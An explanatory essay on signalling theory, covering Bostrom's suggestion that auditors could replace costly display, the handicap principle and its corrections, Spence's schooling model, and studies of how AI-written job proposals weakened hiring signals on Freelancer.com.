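# Costly Signals, Audits and Verifiable Commitments Among Advanced Agents

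## Bostrom's proposal and the ideas needed to judge it

Signalling theory studies how animals, people and organisations inform others about traits that nobody can see directly. Biologists use it to explain extravagant plumage, economists to explain product guarantees and anthropologists to explain demanding religious rituals. Anyone can claim to be strong, rich or reliable, so such a claim is worth believing only if it is hard to fake, very often because the signal uses up a lot of resources. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) questioned whether technologically mature beings would keep spending resources this way, and suggested that they might hire auditors instead. He also speculated that they might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance.

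### The hope that play would survive as a signal

Bostrom raises auditing as part of an argument that competition could eliminate most of what people value, even though life on Earth has so far evolved towards greater complexity, consciousness and cooperation. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In the first, uploads (human minds running on computers after a detailed scan of the brain) outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, which do it better, until no conscious being remains. In the second, which Bostrom calls All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers may stay conscious but do nothing except work, because humour, dancing, sport, friendship and art take up time, and agents who give them up outcompete those who do not. Easy copying would intensify the competition, since an upload population could double in days or less, pushing average income close to subsistence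 and leaving little for hobbies.

Bostrom restated the worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group, summarises the book's end point as an advanced civilisation "with nobody there to benefit". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a July 2025 talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, compared consciousness under extreme competition to the holidays that a demanding employer refuses to give. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson, whom the reading group's post quotes at length, points out that foragers often despised the farmers' way of life, and advises people to study their likely descendants in some detail before disowning them.

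Before attacking the idea, Bostrom makes the case that play and art might survive because of what they signal. People already spend heavily on parties, poetry, fashion and sport, none of which is useful in a narrow sense, and other species have extravagances too, such as the peacock's tail. An evolutionary explanation is that these are hard-to-fake signals of health, status, wealth, good allies or readiness to fight. Hanson takes a similar view in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)*, where he describes art as roughly impressive things that are hard to do and seem to have little other purpose. If that is why art exists, it can survive without being otherwise useful. Future agents will still want to know things about one another, and perhaps those that make music, or those that are conscious at all, will have an advantage because others can learn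 something reliable about them from it.

Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many flamboyant displays in nature serve to attract mates, but technologically mature beings may reproduce asexually, as uploads would by copying themselves. They may also have better ways of proving things about themselves, since auditing firms could verify by direct inspection that a client has the attribute it claims. And if display does survive, it need not be a kind worth having. Bostrom's example, from a working paper by E. Kansa, is the potlatch of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, a ceremony in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of accumulated wealth. Displays like this could show who was rich without producing any music.

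These reasons differ in strength. Asexual reproduction would remove only one audience for display, potential mates. Rivals and business partners would still want to know about an agent's allies, resources and ability to win a fight, all of which are on Bostrom's own list of what displays convey. The potlatch is an example of worthless display, but it doesn't show that display is usually worthless. The argument from auditing is stronger than either, because auditing would remove the need for display even where one agent badly wants to convince another.

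Bostrom supports his proposal with a comparison to lending. To judge whether an applicant has money, professional lenders rely more on bank statements and ownership certificates than on designer suits and Rolex watches. An honest applicant would have to buy the watch but can produce a true bank statement for almost nothing, while a false statement requires forgery. Bostrom argues that an audited claim would still be reliable because it would be costly to fake, but a truthful one could be much cheaper to send.

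Yet people still buy Rolexes, even though bank statements have existed for a long time. Part of the reason must be that a lender is in an unusual position. It can demand documents, it knows how to read them, and the sum at stake is large enough to justify the effort. Dinner guests can't do this, and a man who passed his bank statement around the table would seem rude. So auditing replaces display only when it is easy and acceptable for the particular people who want to know.

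### Hidden qualities and the price of proving them

Here, a *quality* is a property of an agent that matters to others but that they cannot see directly, such as a borrower's ability to repay. A *signal* is an action or trait by which an agent informs others about its quality. A *display* is a signal that the sender spends resources on sending, such as a Rolex worn to show wealth, but not a bank statement.

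Hidden quality can ruin a market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains this with George Akerlof's example of used cars, where the hidden property belongs to the goods. Suppose, to put figures on it, that half the cars for sale are sound and half are "lemons", cars with hidden defects. Buyers would pay up to 10,000 dollars for a sound car and 4,000 for a lemon. Owners would part with a sound car for 8,000 and a lemon for 2,000. Every car could change hands to the benefit of both sides if buyers could tell the two apart. They cannot, so they offer at most the average value of 7,000 dollars, and the owners of sound cars keep them. In general, if λ is the share of lemons, *w*<sub>L</sub> and *w*<sub>H</sub> are what a lemon and a sound car are worth to buyers, and *v*<sub>H</sub>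 is what a sound car is worth to its owner, the sound cars leave the market whenever

*v*<sub>H</sub> > λ*w*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)*w*<sub>H</sub>.

A guarantee can bring them back, provided that it costs the two kinds of seller different amounts. Let the seller promise to pay for repairs, and let those repairs come to 300 dollars on average for a sound car and 7,000 for a lemon. Buyers who treat the guarantee as proof of soundness will pay 6,000 dollars more for a car that has one. The owner of a sound car spends 300 dollars to gain 6,000. The owner of a lemon would have to spend 7,000 for the same gain, and does better to sell without a guarantee. The 300 dollars is the *honest cost*, what a truthful sender pays to be believed. The 7,000 is the *cost of faking*, what a sender without the quality would pay, in effort or penalties, to pass as having it. The guarantee works because

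honest cost < gain from being believed < cost of faking.

Sellers of sound cars and sellers of lemons now behave differently, so buyers can tell them apart, and nobody has a reason to act differently. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*. If a lemon cost only 5,000 dollars to repair, its owner would also gain by offering the guarantee, and the equilibrium would collapse. In a *pooling equilibrium*, agents of different quality all send the same signal, so receivers learn nothing from it. For example, the owner of a lemon pays no more than other sellers to print "runs well" in a newspaper advertisement, so everyone prints it.

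The uninformed side can also do the sorting. An insurer that cannot tell which customers are accident-prone may let them choose between full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. In the model the Academy takes from Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, high-risk customers choose full cover and low-risk customers choose partial cover. A single policy for everybody could not last in this model, because a rival insurer would lure the low-risk customers away.

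The inequality can hold even when the cost to honest senders is small. A commenter on Hanson's blog post *Toward Better Signals* gives the example of a bank card and its PIN, which are easy for the account holder to obtain and remember but hard for an impostor to get. Another commenter suggests that the ideal signal would be free for those who have the attribute and impossible for everyone else. In management research, *Signaling Theory*, by Connelly, Certo and colleagues, similarly describes the best signals as highly costly for low-quality senders and less costly for high-quality ones. Bostrom's case for auditors is, in effect, an argument for widening that gap by lowering the cost to honest senders.

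Proof of any sort matters only where sender and receiver have a conflict of interest, so that the sender might gain by misleading, as a car salesman might with a customer. In *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, the anthropologist Lee Cronk (2005) adds that hard-to-fake signals arise where the two sides are generally at odds but a particular sender and receiver would both gain from the truth. Employers have good reason to distrust job applicants as a group, but an able applicant and an employer who needs one both benefit if the ability comes to light. Cronk also notes that some signals are reliable without being costly because people who lack the quality cannot produce them, which is nearly true of a fluent local accent.

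In an *audit*, the receiver or a third party inspects an agent directly, rather than relying on a signal, to establish whether it has a claimed quality. Similarly, a used-car buyer might bring a mechanic to inspect the car. The mechanic's fee is a *checking cost*, which is what the receiver or someone acting for the receiver spends to verify a claim. When that cost is too high, people act on claims they have not verified. Cronk mentions a would-be rebel who hears a regime threaten punishment and cannot risk finding out whether the threat is real.

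Designers of AI agents face a mild version of the same problem, because free-form explanations are hard to verify automatically and can be persuasive even when false. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes that agents send each other their reasons as a set of structured claims (for instance, that a risk is within its limit) and a short explanatory text. A program can easily check some of the structured claims. The aim is to check consistency, which falls well short of full proof.

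### What an agent is and what it will do

A bank statement shows that a borrower can repay, but not that the borrower will. The lender therefore also wants a *commitment*, a restriction that an agent places on its own later actions. The lender wants this commitment to be verifiable, meaning that others can check that the restriction holds. A mortgage comes close, because a borrower who defaults loses the house, and the lender can check a public register for other claims on it.

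An episode that Cronk takes from Robert Axelrod's account of the First World War shows the difference between the two kinds of proof. During the tacit truces of trench warfare, German snipers would fire at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. This honest signal of marksmanship showed the British that the snipers could retaliate if the truce failed, but it gave no assurance that they would hold their fire the next morning.

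The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar distinction in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), where he asks why states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. One explanation is that each state has private information about its capabilities and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is that states may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement. This second problem could remain even if each state knew the other's capabilities and resolve perfectly.

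Commitments are harder to prove because they concern conduct that has not happened yet. An agent's present motives are some guide to that conduct, and an auditor might one day be able to examine them directly, but motives change. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes to make the copying of minds almost perfectly reliable, but he doubts that advanced beings could predict how growth, learning, new capacities and the recombination of mental modules would affect their values. An audit of an agent's motives could therefore be accurate when it is done and worthless a century later. Circumstances change too, so an agent with steady values may face a temptation that no auditor thought to test.

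The verifier therefore has to confirm that a mechanism will hold whatever the agent later comes to want, and be confident that there is no way around it. Bostrom sketches one such mechanism, called safety pacts, in a footnote. An agent would give others it trusts the power to reverse changes to its mind if they judged that it would have rejected those changes beforehand. The agent's partners would then have to trust these overseers as well.

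The benefits of solving this would be large. Carlsmith names credible and stable commitments as a way out of arms races and other contests that leave every participant worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, gives the example of an AI system that becomes more trustworthy by committing itself to erase any private information revealed to it. They also call the ability to make binding commitments dual-use. An agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat, which helps extortionists and may leave nobody able to back down in a crisis.

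### Four questions to ask of any proof

Bostrom's comparison of the bank statement with the watch covers what applicants pay. It leaves out the lender's trouble in checking, and it takes the honesty of the bank for granted. A fair test of auditing against display has to include both, so it asks four things:

- What does the honest party pay?
- What would a faker pay?
- What does checking cost?
- What keeps the checker honest?

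For the bank statement, the honest applicant spends a few minutes getting it, while the faker risks prosecution for fraud. The lender can check it by calling the bank. The bank might be tempted to lie for a good customer, but it could lose its licence and reputation. The watch ties up several thousand dollars of an honest buyer's money, whereas a faker may get by with a replica, and it takes a jeweller to tell the two apart. The question of whether the checker can be trusted hardly arises for the watch, as long as the person who wants to know inspects it themselves.

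The same questions apply to birds with costly ornaments, job applicants, auditors of factories in Gujarat and AI companies, and researchers looking for a hidden goal in a language model. They also apply to proofs of which AI model produced an answer, programs that read each other's code, contracts between AI agents, and the alliances Bostrom imagined, which no member could leave.

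## The peacock's tail and the sparrow's bib

Bostrom's examples of extravagance in nature include the peacock's tail, which biologists used for decades to illustrate the claim that signals are believable because they are costly. This claim is wrong as a general law, and the work that corrected it also explains when receivers can trust a signal that takes few resources to produce. If the law held, auditors could never replace display, because nobody would believe a true report that took almost no resources to produce.

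### Zahavi's handicaps

Charles Darwin saw that a trait which shortens a male's life can still spread if females prefer the males that have it, but he did not explain the preference. Ronald Fisher suggested that the preference could reinforce itself. Once females favour long tails for any reason, their sons inherit long tails and their daughters inherit the preference, so tails lengthen over generations until the danger to survival outweighs the advantage in mating.

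In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that females prefer long tails because they are dangerous to the males that grow them. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces the argument through Zahavi's papers. A long tail is a test because weak males that grow one soon die. A male that survives with a long tail has passed, and a longer tail is a harder test. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and extended it to every kind of signal, even those between the cells of a body. He later argued that waste makes a signal reliable, since only an animal with plenty to spare can be wasteful and survive. The economist Thorstein Veblen had explained the luxuries of the rich in much the same way in 1899.

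Other biologists were unconvinced. John Maynard Smith pointed out that a female who chooses a handicapped male passes the handicap to her young along with his good genes, and in early mathematical models, a preference for handicaps did not last. Richard Dawkins remarked that, on Zahavi's logic, males ought to evolve with one leg and one eye. In 1977 Zahavi added a second explanation, in which each male fits his ornament to his own condition, because the same tail burdens a weak male more than a strong one. Weak males therefore never grow long tails, whereas in his first explanation they grew them and died.

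Alan Grafen's 1990 model seemed to settle the matter in Zahavi's favour. Males in the model differ in quality, which females cannot see. Each male chooses how much to advertise, and the same level of advertising costs a worse male more. Grafen found a stable state in which better males advertise more, females judge them correctly, and advertising is costly. He concluded that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap", and that persuasive signalling necessarily involves waste.

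Textbooks adopted the handicap principle because of this result. Penn and Számadó argue that it supported only the second of Zahavi's explanations, and that the model was virtually identical to one the economist Michael Spence had already published about education. In Grafen's model, males signal honestly because signalling has a higher cost for bad males than for good ones, so the cost to good males need not be high.

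### Why an honest signal can be nearly free

In fact they may pay almost nothing, as Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed. They begin with a deliberately crude case. A male of true quality *q* sends a signal that claims quality *s*, at a cost of

*D*(*q*, *s*) = 0 if *s* ≤ *q*, and ∞ if *s* > *q*.

Suppose a male can claim any quality up to his true one without harm, but dies if he claims more. Every male gains from seeming better than he is, so each claims as much as he can without dying, which is his true quality. Females can then infer each male's quality from his signal. This is a separating equilibrium in which honest signaling does the signaler no harm.

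Real costs do not jump from nothing to infinity, so Lachmann and colleagues show that a smooth curve can do the same work. In the simplest case, let *B*(*s*) be what a male gains when females treat him as having quality *s*. He chooses the claim that makes *B*(*s*) − *D*(*q*, *s*) as large as possible. For that claim to be the truth, the cost of claiming more must be rising exactly as fast as the benefit at the true value:

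∂*D*(*q*, *s*)/∂*s* = d*B*(*s*)/d*s* at *s* = *q*.

A male would gain by exaggerating a little if, at the honest level, the cost of his signal rose more slowly than the benefit, and by understating if it rose faster. For any larger claim, the added cost must also exceed the added benefit, or he might gain from a big lie even where a small one would not help him.

This condition fixes the slope of the cost curve at the true value, but not its height. An honest male's total cost is the sum of all the small increases between sending no signal and sending the true one, so it can be tiny if the curve stays almost flat for most of the way and bends upwards just before the true value.

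A simple family of curves makes this concrete. Let each extra point of perceived quality be worth 1 unit to the male, and let a claim of *s* cost (*q*/*n*)(*s*/*q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where a larger *n* gives a sharper bend. At the true value the cost always rises by 1 unit per point, so the truth is always the best claim. For a male whose quality is 5, the figures are:

| Sharpness of bend (*n*) | Cost of truthfully claiming 5 | Cost of claiming 6 | Net loss from lying |
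|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.60 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.49 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 9.58 | 8.33 |

The honest male gives up half of what he gains under the gentlest curve, but only a twentieth under the sharpest. Lying is barely worse than telling the truth under the gentlest curve, while under the sharpest it would leave him worse off than if he had never signalled.

Lachmann and colleagues rebuilt two well-known models in this way, Grafen's and one by H. C. J. Godfray about nestlings begging for food. They brought the cost of honest signals below 0.01 in the first and 0.001 in the second, on the models' own scales of fitness. Honesty was costly in the original versions because Grafen and Godfray fixed the shape of the cost curve in advance. Godfray, for instance, assumed that a given cry costs every chick the same, however hungry it is.

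A later proof by Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, covers a much wider class of models. They separate the cost curve into its height, slope and curvature at the honest signal. Honesty and stability restrict the slope and curvature but not the height, so an honest signal can have a high cost, no cost or even a direct benefit for its sender. They trace Grafen's result that honest signals are costly to two extra assumptions, that a stronger signal always costs more and that the worst males send no signal and incur no cost. They also note that all such models, including their own, show that an honest state would last if a population reached it, but not that evolution would take it there.

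Biologists therefore learn little about honesty by measuring the costs that honest animals bear. They would have to make an animal exaggerate and see what happens to it. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the peacock's train did not hinder movement, and in which males with longer trains took off faster. These findings count against the idea of the tail as a burden, but they do not rule out other costs, such as those of growing the feathers, or show what a weak male would suffer if he grew the same train. Nestlings pose a similar problem. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025) notes that the costs of begging may appear only when chicks beg at deceptive levels, which is hard to arrange because a chick that has eaten enough does not beg voluntarily.

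### Why sparrows can afford cheap signals

Lachmann and colleagues argue that a sharp bend in the cost curve is most likely to come from other animals, and they compare the peacock with the house sparrow to explain why. The male sparrow's bib, a black patch on his throat, takes very few resources to grow. On the standard account, a large bib marks a good fighter, and rivals attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength.

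A peahen is trying to judge a male's genes, but their effects show only in the survival and fertility of her young, long after she has chosen, and even then chance plays a large part. She can't check his quality in time or punish him if he deceived her. The tail can therefore be reliable only if growing and carrying it penalizes males who exaggerate. A sparrow who wants to know whether a rival can fight, by contrast, can find out by moving closer or, at worst, by starting a fight.

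The checks do not have to be frequent. Suppose a bluffer gains food worth 1 unit whenever a rival backs down, but is beaten whenever a rival challenges him and loses the equivalent of 9 units. He then loses more than he gains by bluffing if rivals challenge him in more than one encounter out of ten.

Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals and people will use cheap signals where their interests coincide or where the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals otherwise. They expect people to use costly signals in one-off dealings, when describing things nobody can check, and when the gain from lying would exceed the loss from any likely punishment. Bostrom's loan applicant, for example, can rely on a bank statement because the lender can check it.

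People's reactions to lies can also produce the right sort of cost curve. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a dealer selling a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. If the dealer says 30, the buyer may later sue, start a fight or ruin the dealer's reputation. If the dealer says 10, the buyer has no reason to be angry. The cost of a claim is therefore flat below the truth and steep above it, much as in the toy model.

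Penalties of this kind can apply to a whole statement, whereas production costs apply to its parts. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of a man who asks a relative for food using only the words "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If the effort of saying each word were what kept him honest, "two" would have to be hard enough to say that he wouldn't ask for a second goat he didn't need. Asking for two apples would then take more effort than the apples were worth. If the relative instead punishes false requests as a whole, the words themselves can be easy to say.

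Such penalties may also last longer than the burden of producing a signal. Natural selection favours peacocks that grow the same tail with fewer resources, and enough of these savings could make the tail worthless as a signal. A sparrow has no similar way to make his rivals' attacks less painful.

The drawback is that a signaller's penalty depends on the signal others think he sent. If sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds will get into harmful fights. In a worked example by Lachmann and colleagues, honest signallers incur no cost when receivers perceive signals perfectly. Random errors in perception smooth out the sharp bend in the cost curve, and honest signallers then incur a cost too. Steep penalties therefore favour precise signals. By the same logic, an inspector who makes mistakes and punishes severely can do honest people considerable harm.

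The house sparrow's bib is a doubtful example of a status signal. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 published studies of house sparrows with six unpublished ones. The average link between bib size and dominance was small, and its margin of error included zero. The unpublished data showed essentially no link, and the link in published studies had shrunk over the years. Evidence from other animals is no more settled. *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status* (Sánchez-Tójar and D'Amelio, 2026) re-analysed a broader survey of colour and aggression after correcting errors in its data and calculations. It found a weak average correlation of about 0.19, with so much variation that a similar new study might find a strong correlation in either direction.

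*Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes an experiment that shows the penalty for a false signal more clearly. The researchers darkened or paled a facial stripe on cooperative cichlid fish. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls. Fish with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much, even though their signal was an understatement. The fish may attack any rival whose face does not match its behaviour, which would still penalise false signals.

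### The Budapest experiment

Experimenters can set the costs directly if the signallers are people. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, did this with 196 students in Budapest. In each round the computer assigned players to be senders or receivers, and made half the senders high quality and half low quality. A sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, each with its own price, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. Any sender who got it earned 1,200 forints. The receiver earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

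The experiment varied two things independently. The first was how much more one symbol, the "strong" signal, cost than the other: nothing for everyone, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 200 for high-quality senders and 1,500 for low-quality ones. Only the last arrangement should produce honesty, because the 1,200 forints are worth paying an extra 200 for, but not an extra 1,500. The second was the honest cost, which is what high-quality senders paid for the strong signal. They paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100. This gave nine treatments, and every group of students played three of them for 20 rounds each.

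| Extra price of the strong signal | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for all senders | 56% | 52% |
| 200 for high quality, 1,500 for low quality | 71% | 58% |

The cost of the strong signal to high-quality senders made no significant difference to honesty. Senders were honest 60% of the time when high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, 57% when it was free and 59% when they received money for it. In one of the treatments that paid them, a high-quality sender got 100 forints for the strong signal but could have had 300 for the weak one. Sending the honest signal therefore still meant giving up 200 forints, and low-quality senders would have had to give up far more to send the strong signal.

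This is good evidence that honest senders need not pay. It is weaker evidence about large costs, because the honest cost varied by only 200 forints, against a prize of 1,200. The design may also have encouraged honesty throughout. Számadó and colleagues note that players took turns in all the roles, and that receivers and high-quality senders both do better when signals are honest. Without any price difference, groups still developed their own conventions about what the symbols meant, but these differed between groups and so cancelled out in the average.

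Even in the best condition, receivers were right only 58% of the time, a little better than chance. This was partly their own fault, since they would have been right 71% of the time if they had always trusted the strong signal and rejected the weak one. Behaviour was still improving when the games ended. By the last rounds, about 65% of high-quality senders were using the strong signal, while more than 90% of low-quality senders avoided it. The right incentives made honesty possible, but people needed time to learn what the signals meant and start relying on them.

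### When honesty has to be expensive

Some signals probably do reduce the sender's fitness, and the corrected theory can explain why. Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest signals can avoid a large loss of fitness only if dishonest ones would cause a larger loss, which may not be true in nature. If the main danger of begging is that a predator hears it, a loud cry is as risky for a chick that has eaten as for a hungry one.

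The Sir Philip Sidney game, a simple model by Maynard Smith, shows what happens when a signal lowers every sender's fitness by the same amount. In one example, a chick has a fitness of 1 if its parent feeds it. Without food, a hungry chick loses 0.8 and a healthy one loses 0.5. Feeding the chick lowers the parent's fitness by 0.3, and the chick counts half of this as its own loss because the two are closely related. A healthy chick therefore gains 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from being fed, so crying must lower its fitness by at least that much to stop it from bluffing. A hungry chick must lose the same amount, more than a third of its fitness, to be believed.

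However, this kind of honest signalling may seldom evolve. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated 1,000 random versions of the game in which fully honest signalling would be stable, each from 1,000 starting populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting population reached fully honest signalling. When chicks had a cry that reduced their chance of survival only slightly, as well as one that reduced it more, a partly honest state was much more likely to emerge. In that state, hungry chicks use the less harmful cry, some healthy chicks use it too, and parents respond only some of the time. Parents get less information, but chicks avoid the more harmful cry.

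The best case for costly display comes from a model that Grafen himself helped to write. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, accept that honest signals can be cheap and ask when they will be. They start with a trait that varies with quality before anyone uses it as a signal. Stronger birds may, for instance, fly best with slightly longer tails. Let *n*(*q*) be the tail length that would suit a male of quality *q* if no female were watching, and let it grow by β for each extra point of quality. If females see a tail of length *a* and judge the male to have quality *p*, then in suitable units his fitness is

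*w* = e<sup>*p*</sup> × e<sup>−(*a* − *n*(*q*))²/2</sup>.

The first factor is his reward for impressing females, and the second is the harm from having a tail that does not suit him. A weak male who copies a strong male's tail ends up further from his own best length than the strong male is from his, so the tail automatically harms him more.

The signals are always honest in this model, but their cost depends on β. When β is large, strong and weak males naturally have very different tails, so copying is costly and strong males need to exaggerate very little. When β is small, copying is less costly at first, and strong males must grow much longer tails to stand apart. For high-quality males, the exaggeration approaches 1/β. An exaggeration of that size reduces the second factor by about 12% when β is 2 and by about 86% when β is 0.5.

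Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that barn swallows may be near the end of this range where honest signalling takes few resources, because the tail length that is best for flight already conveys most of what a female needs to know. Peacocks may have started from a much weaker link between tail and quality. Both are hypotheses, and nobody has measured β for the peacock's ancestors. But the model gives a clear reason for extravagant display: honest senders put the most resources into signalling when faking would otherwise be easy. Anything that made faking harder, as Bostrom's auditors would, could let them signal with fewer resources.

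### The four questions

Growing and carrying a train burdens an honest peacock, though apparently less than Zahavi supposed. A weak male who faked one should lose more than he gained, but biologists have not measured that loss. A peahen can easily inspect the train, though she cannot check the genes behind it. Because she judges it herself, she does not have to wonder whether someone else's report is true.

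If the bib works as Lachmann and colleagues describe, an honest sparrow suffers little beyond the occasional fight with a rival who misreads him, while a faker gets beaten. Testing a rival is also risky, since it can lead to a fight. A sparrow has no motive to deceive himself about the result, but he may prefer to let other birds take the risk of exposing cheats. Lachmann and colleagues say that a full account of socially enforced honesty would still have to explain how individuals benefit from punishing liars.

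## Degrees, cover letters and hiring tests

An employer choosing among strangers can't test their ability as quickly as a sparrow can test a rival's strength by starting a fight, and may need months to find out how good a new worker is. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence suggested that able people might spend years in education just to prove their ability to employers, even if they learned nothing useful there. Employers can also test applicants, so hiring lets us compare the time and money a display takes with the time and money an audit takes.

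### Spence's model of schooling

The economist David Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* works through a simple version of the model. Less able workers produce 1 unit of output and able workers produce 2, and schooling changes neither figure. *S* years of schooling cost a less able worker *S* units but an able worker only *S*/2, perhaps because able people find studying easier or win scholarships. Employers can see how long each applicant has studied, but not how able they are. Because employers compete for staff, they pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce.

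Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for at least *T* years and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold is then worth 1. A less able worker would have to spend *T* to get there and an able worker *T*/2, so only able workers study if

*T*/2 < 1 < *T*.

This is the same inequality as in the used-car market, with *T*/2 as the cost of an honest signal and *T* as the cost of a fake one. Any threshold between 1 and 2 years satisfies it. The cheapest is just above 1, where each able worker spends about 0.5 on schooling and the less able do not study. Employers' expectations turn out to be right, so they have no reason to change what they pay.

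The 0.5 is wasted, because total output is the same as if nobody had studied. Schooling can leave every worker worse off. If 30% of workers are less able and nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average of 1.7. With schooling, able workers keep 1.5 after paying for it, and the less able earn 1. An able worker who skipped schooling would do worse still, because employers would assume they were less able and offer them 1. Autor shows that a labour market without schooling would also be stable, as would one in which everybody studies for the same short time and employers learn nothing from it. Which of these arises depends on what employers believe about people who have studied.

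The model exaggerates the waste in two ways. First, real schools teach things. Autor sets Spence's account beside an older one in which education raises pay by making people more productive. Under both accounts, people with more schooling earn more, so that fact alone doesn't show which is right. Second, a worker in the model produces the same amount in every job, so employers can't raise output by using what they learn about ability. If ability matters more for surgeons than for cashiers, sorting people by ability does raise output, and some of the 0.5 is not wasted.

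### When a signal becomes cheaper for everyone

It might seem that cheaper signals would reduce the waste. To see why they need not, let a unit of signal cost *c*<sub>L</sub> for less able workers and *c*<sub>H</sub> for able ones. To keep the less able out, employers must demand enough units that reaching the threshold would cost a less able worker at least 1, which means 1/*c*<sub>L</sub> units. An able worker therefore spends

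*c*<sub>H</sub>/*c*<sub>L</sub>,

so the waste depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The unit could be a year of schooling or, equally, an hour's worth of work on a job application. Here are some possible effects of AI on it:

| | Cost per unit, less able | Cost per unit, able | Units employers must demand | What an able worker spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
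| Ten times cheaper for both | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Helps the less able more | 0.1 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Same cost for both | 0.1 | 0.1 | No threshold works | – |

If AI makes the signal ten times cheaper for everyone, able workers have to produce ten times as much of it and save nothing. If AI helps the less able more, able workers end up spending more than before, even though each unit is cheaper. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reaches this result in a fuller model where applicants buy help from an AI company. Easier imitation raises the standard that able applicants have to meet, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them. The company can profit by improving its product for weaker applicants, because stronger ones then need to buy more.

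Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, study workers early in their careers who can pass off AI output as their own. The most able workers buy no AI output and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than they did before it existed, to stay ahead of people who buy some of what they submit. When the work has no value except as a signal, as with most student essays, nobody gains from access to AI as long as employers can still tell workers apart.

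If AI makes a signal as easy for less able people to produce as for able people, the signal stops working. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) describes the same collapse into pooling and recommends redesigning tests so that they are again easier for able people. In practice a signal may fail sooner than the ratio implies, because employers can't always raise the threshold. A student can study for longer, but a cover letter can only be so well tailored to a job, and employers don't want to read one ten times as long.

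### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to written applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of 30 to 250 dollars, between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023 the website gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description, and employers could not see who had used it.

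Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal, such as whether the worker had read the job details and avoided stock phrases. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. A proposal that a worker had copied almost word for word from another application got no points for tailoring. They also measured the time workers took between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

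Employers could learn something from even this small effort. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it tended to score higher, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $25.67. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so a little information beyond the price is very useful to them.

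By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85, and a proposal's score no longer predicted how well the worker would do the job. The average score had risen from 5.16 to 7.50, and proposals written with the website's tool averaged 11.88. Among these, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer reflected each worker's effort.

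To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when applicants could compete only on price. The total loss was only about 1% of the combined gains of workers and employers, partly because workers no longer spent time writing and employers paid lower wages.

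These figures describe a complete breakdown, but in the real market, employers in 2024 still placed some value on a better proposal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website in the months around the tool's launch, using a simpler measure of tailoring based on shared keywords. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring. This is consistent with the simulation, where the hiring rate fell by only 1.5% and the main harm was that employers picked the wrong people.

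Studies in other settings support the same conclusion. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites experiments on hiring and start-up investing in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4 to 9% less accurate. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not win them more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that matter less to recruiters.

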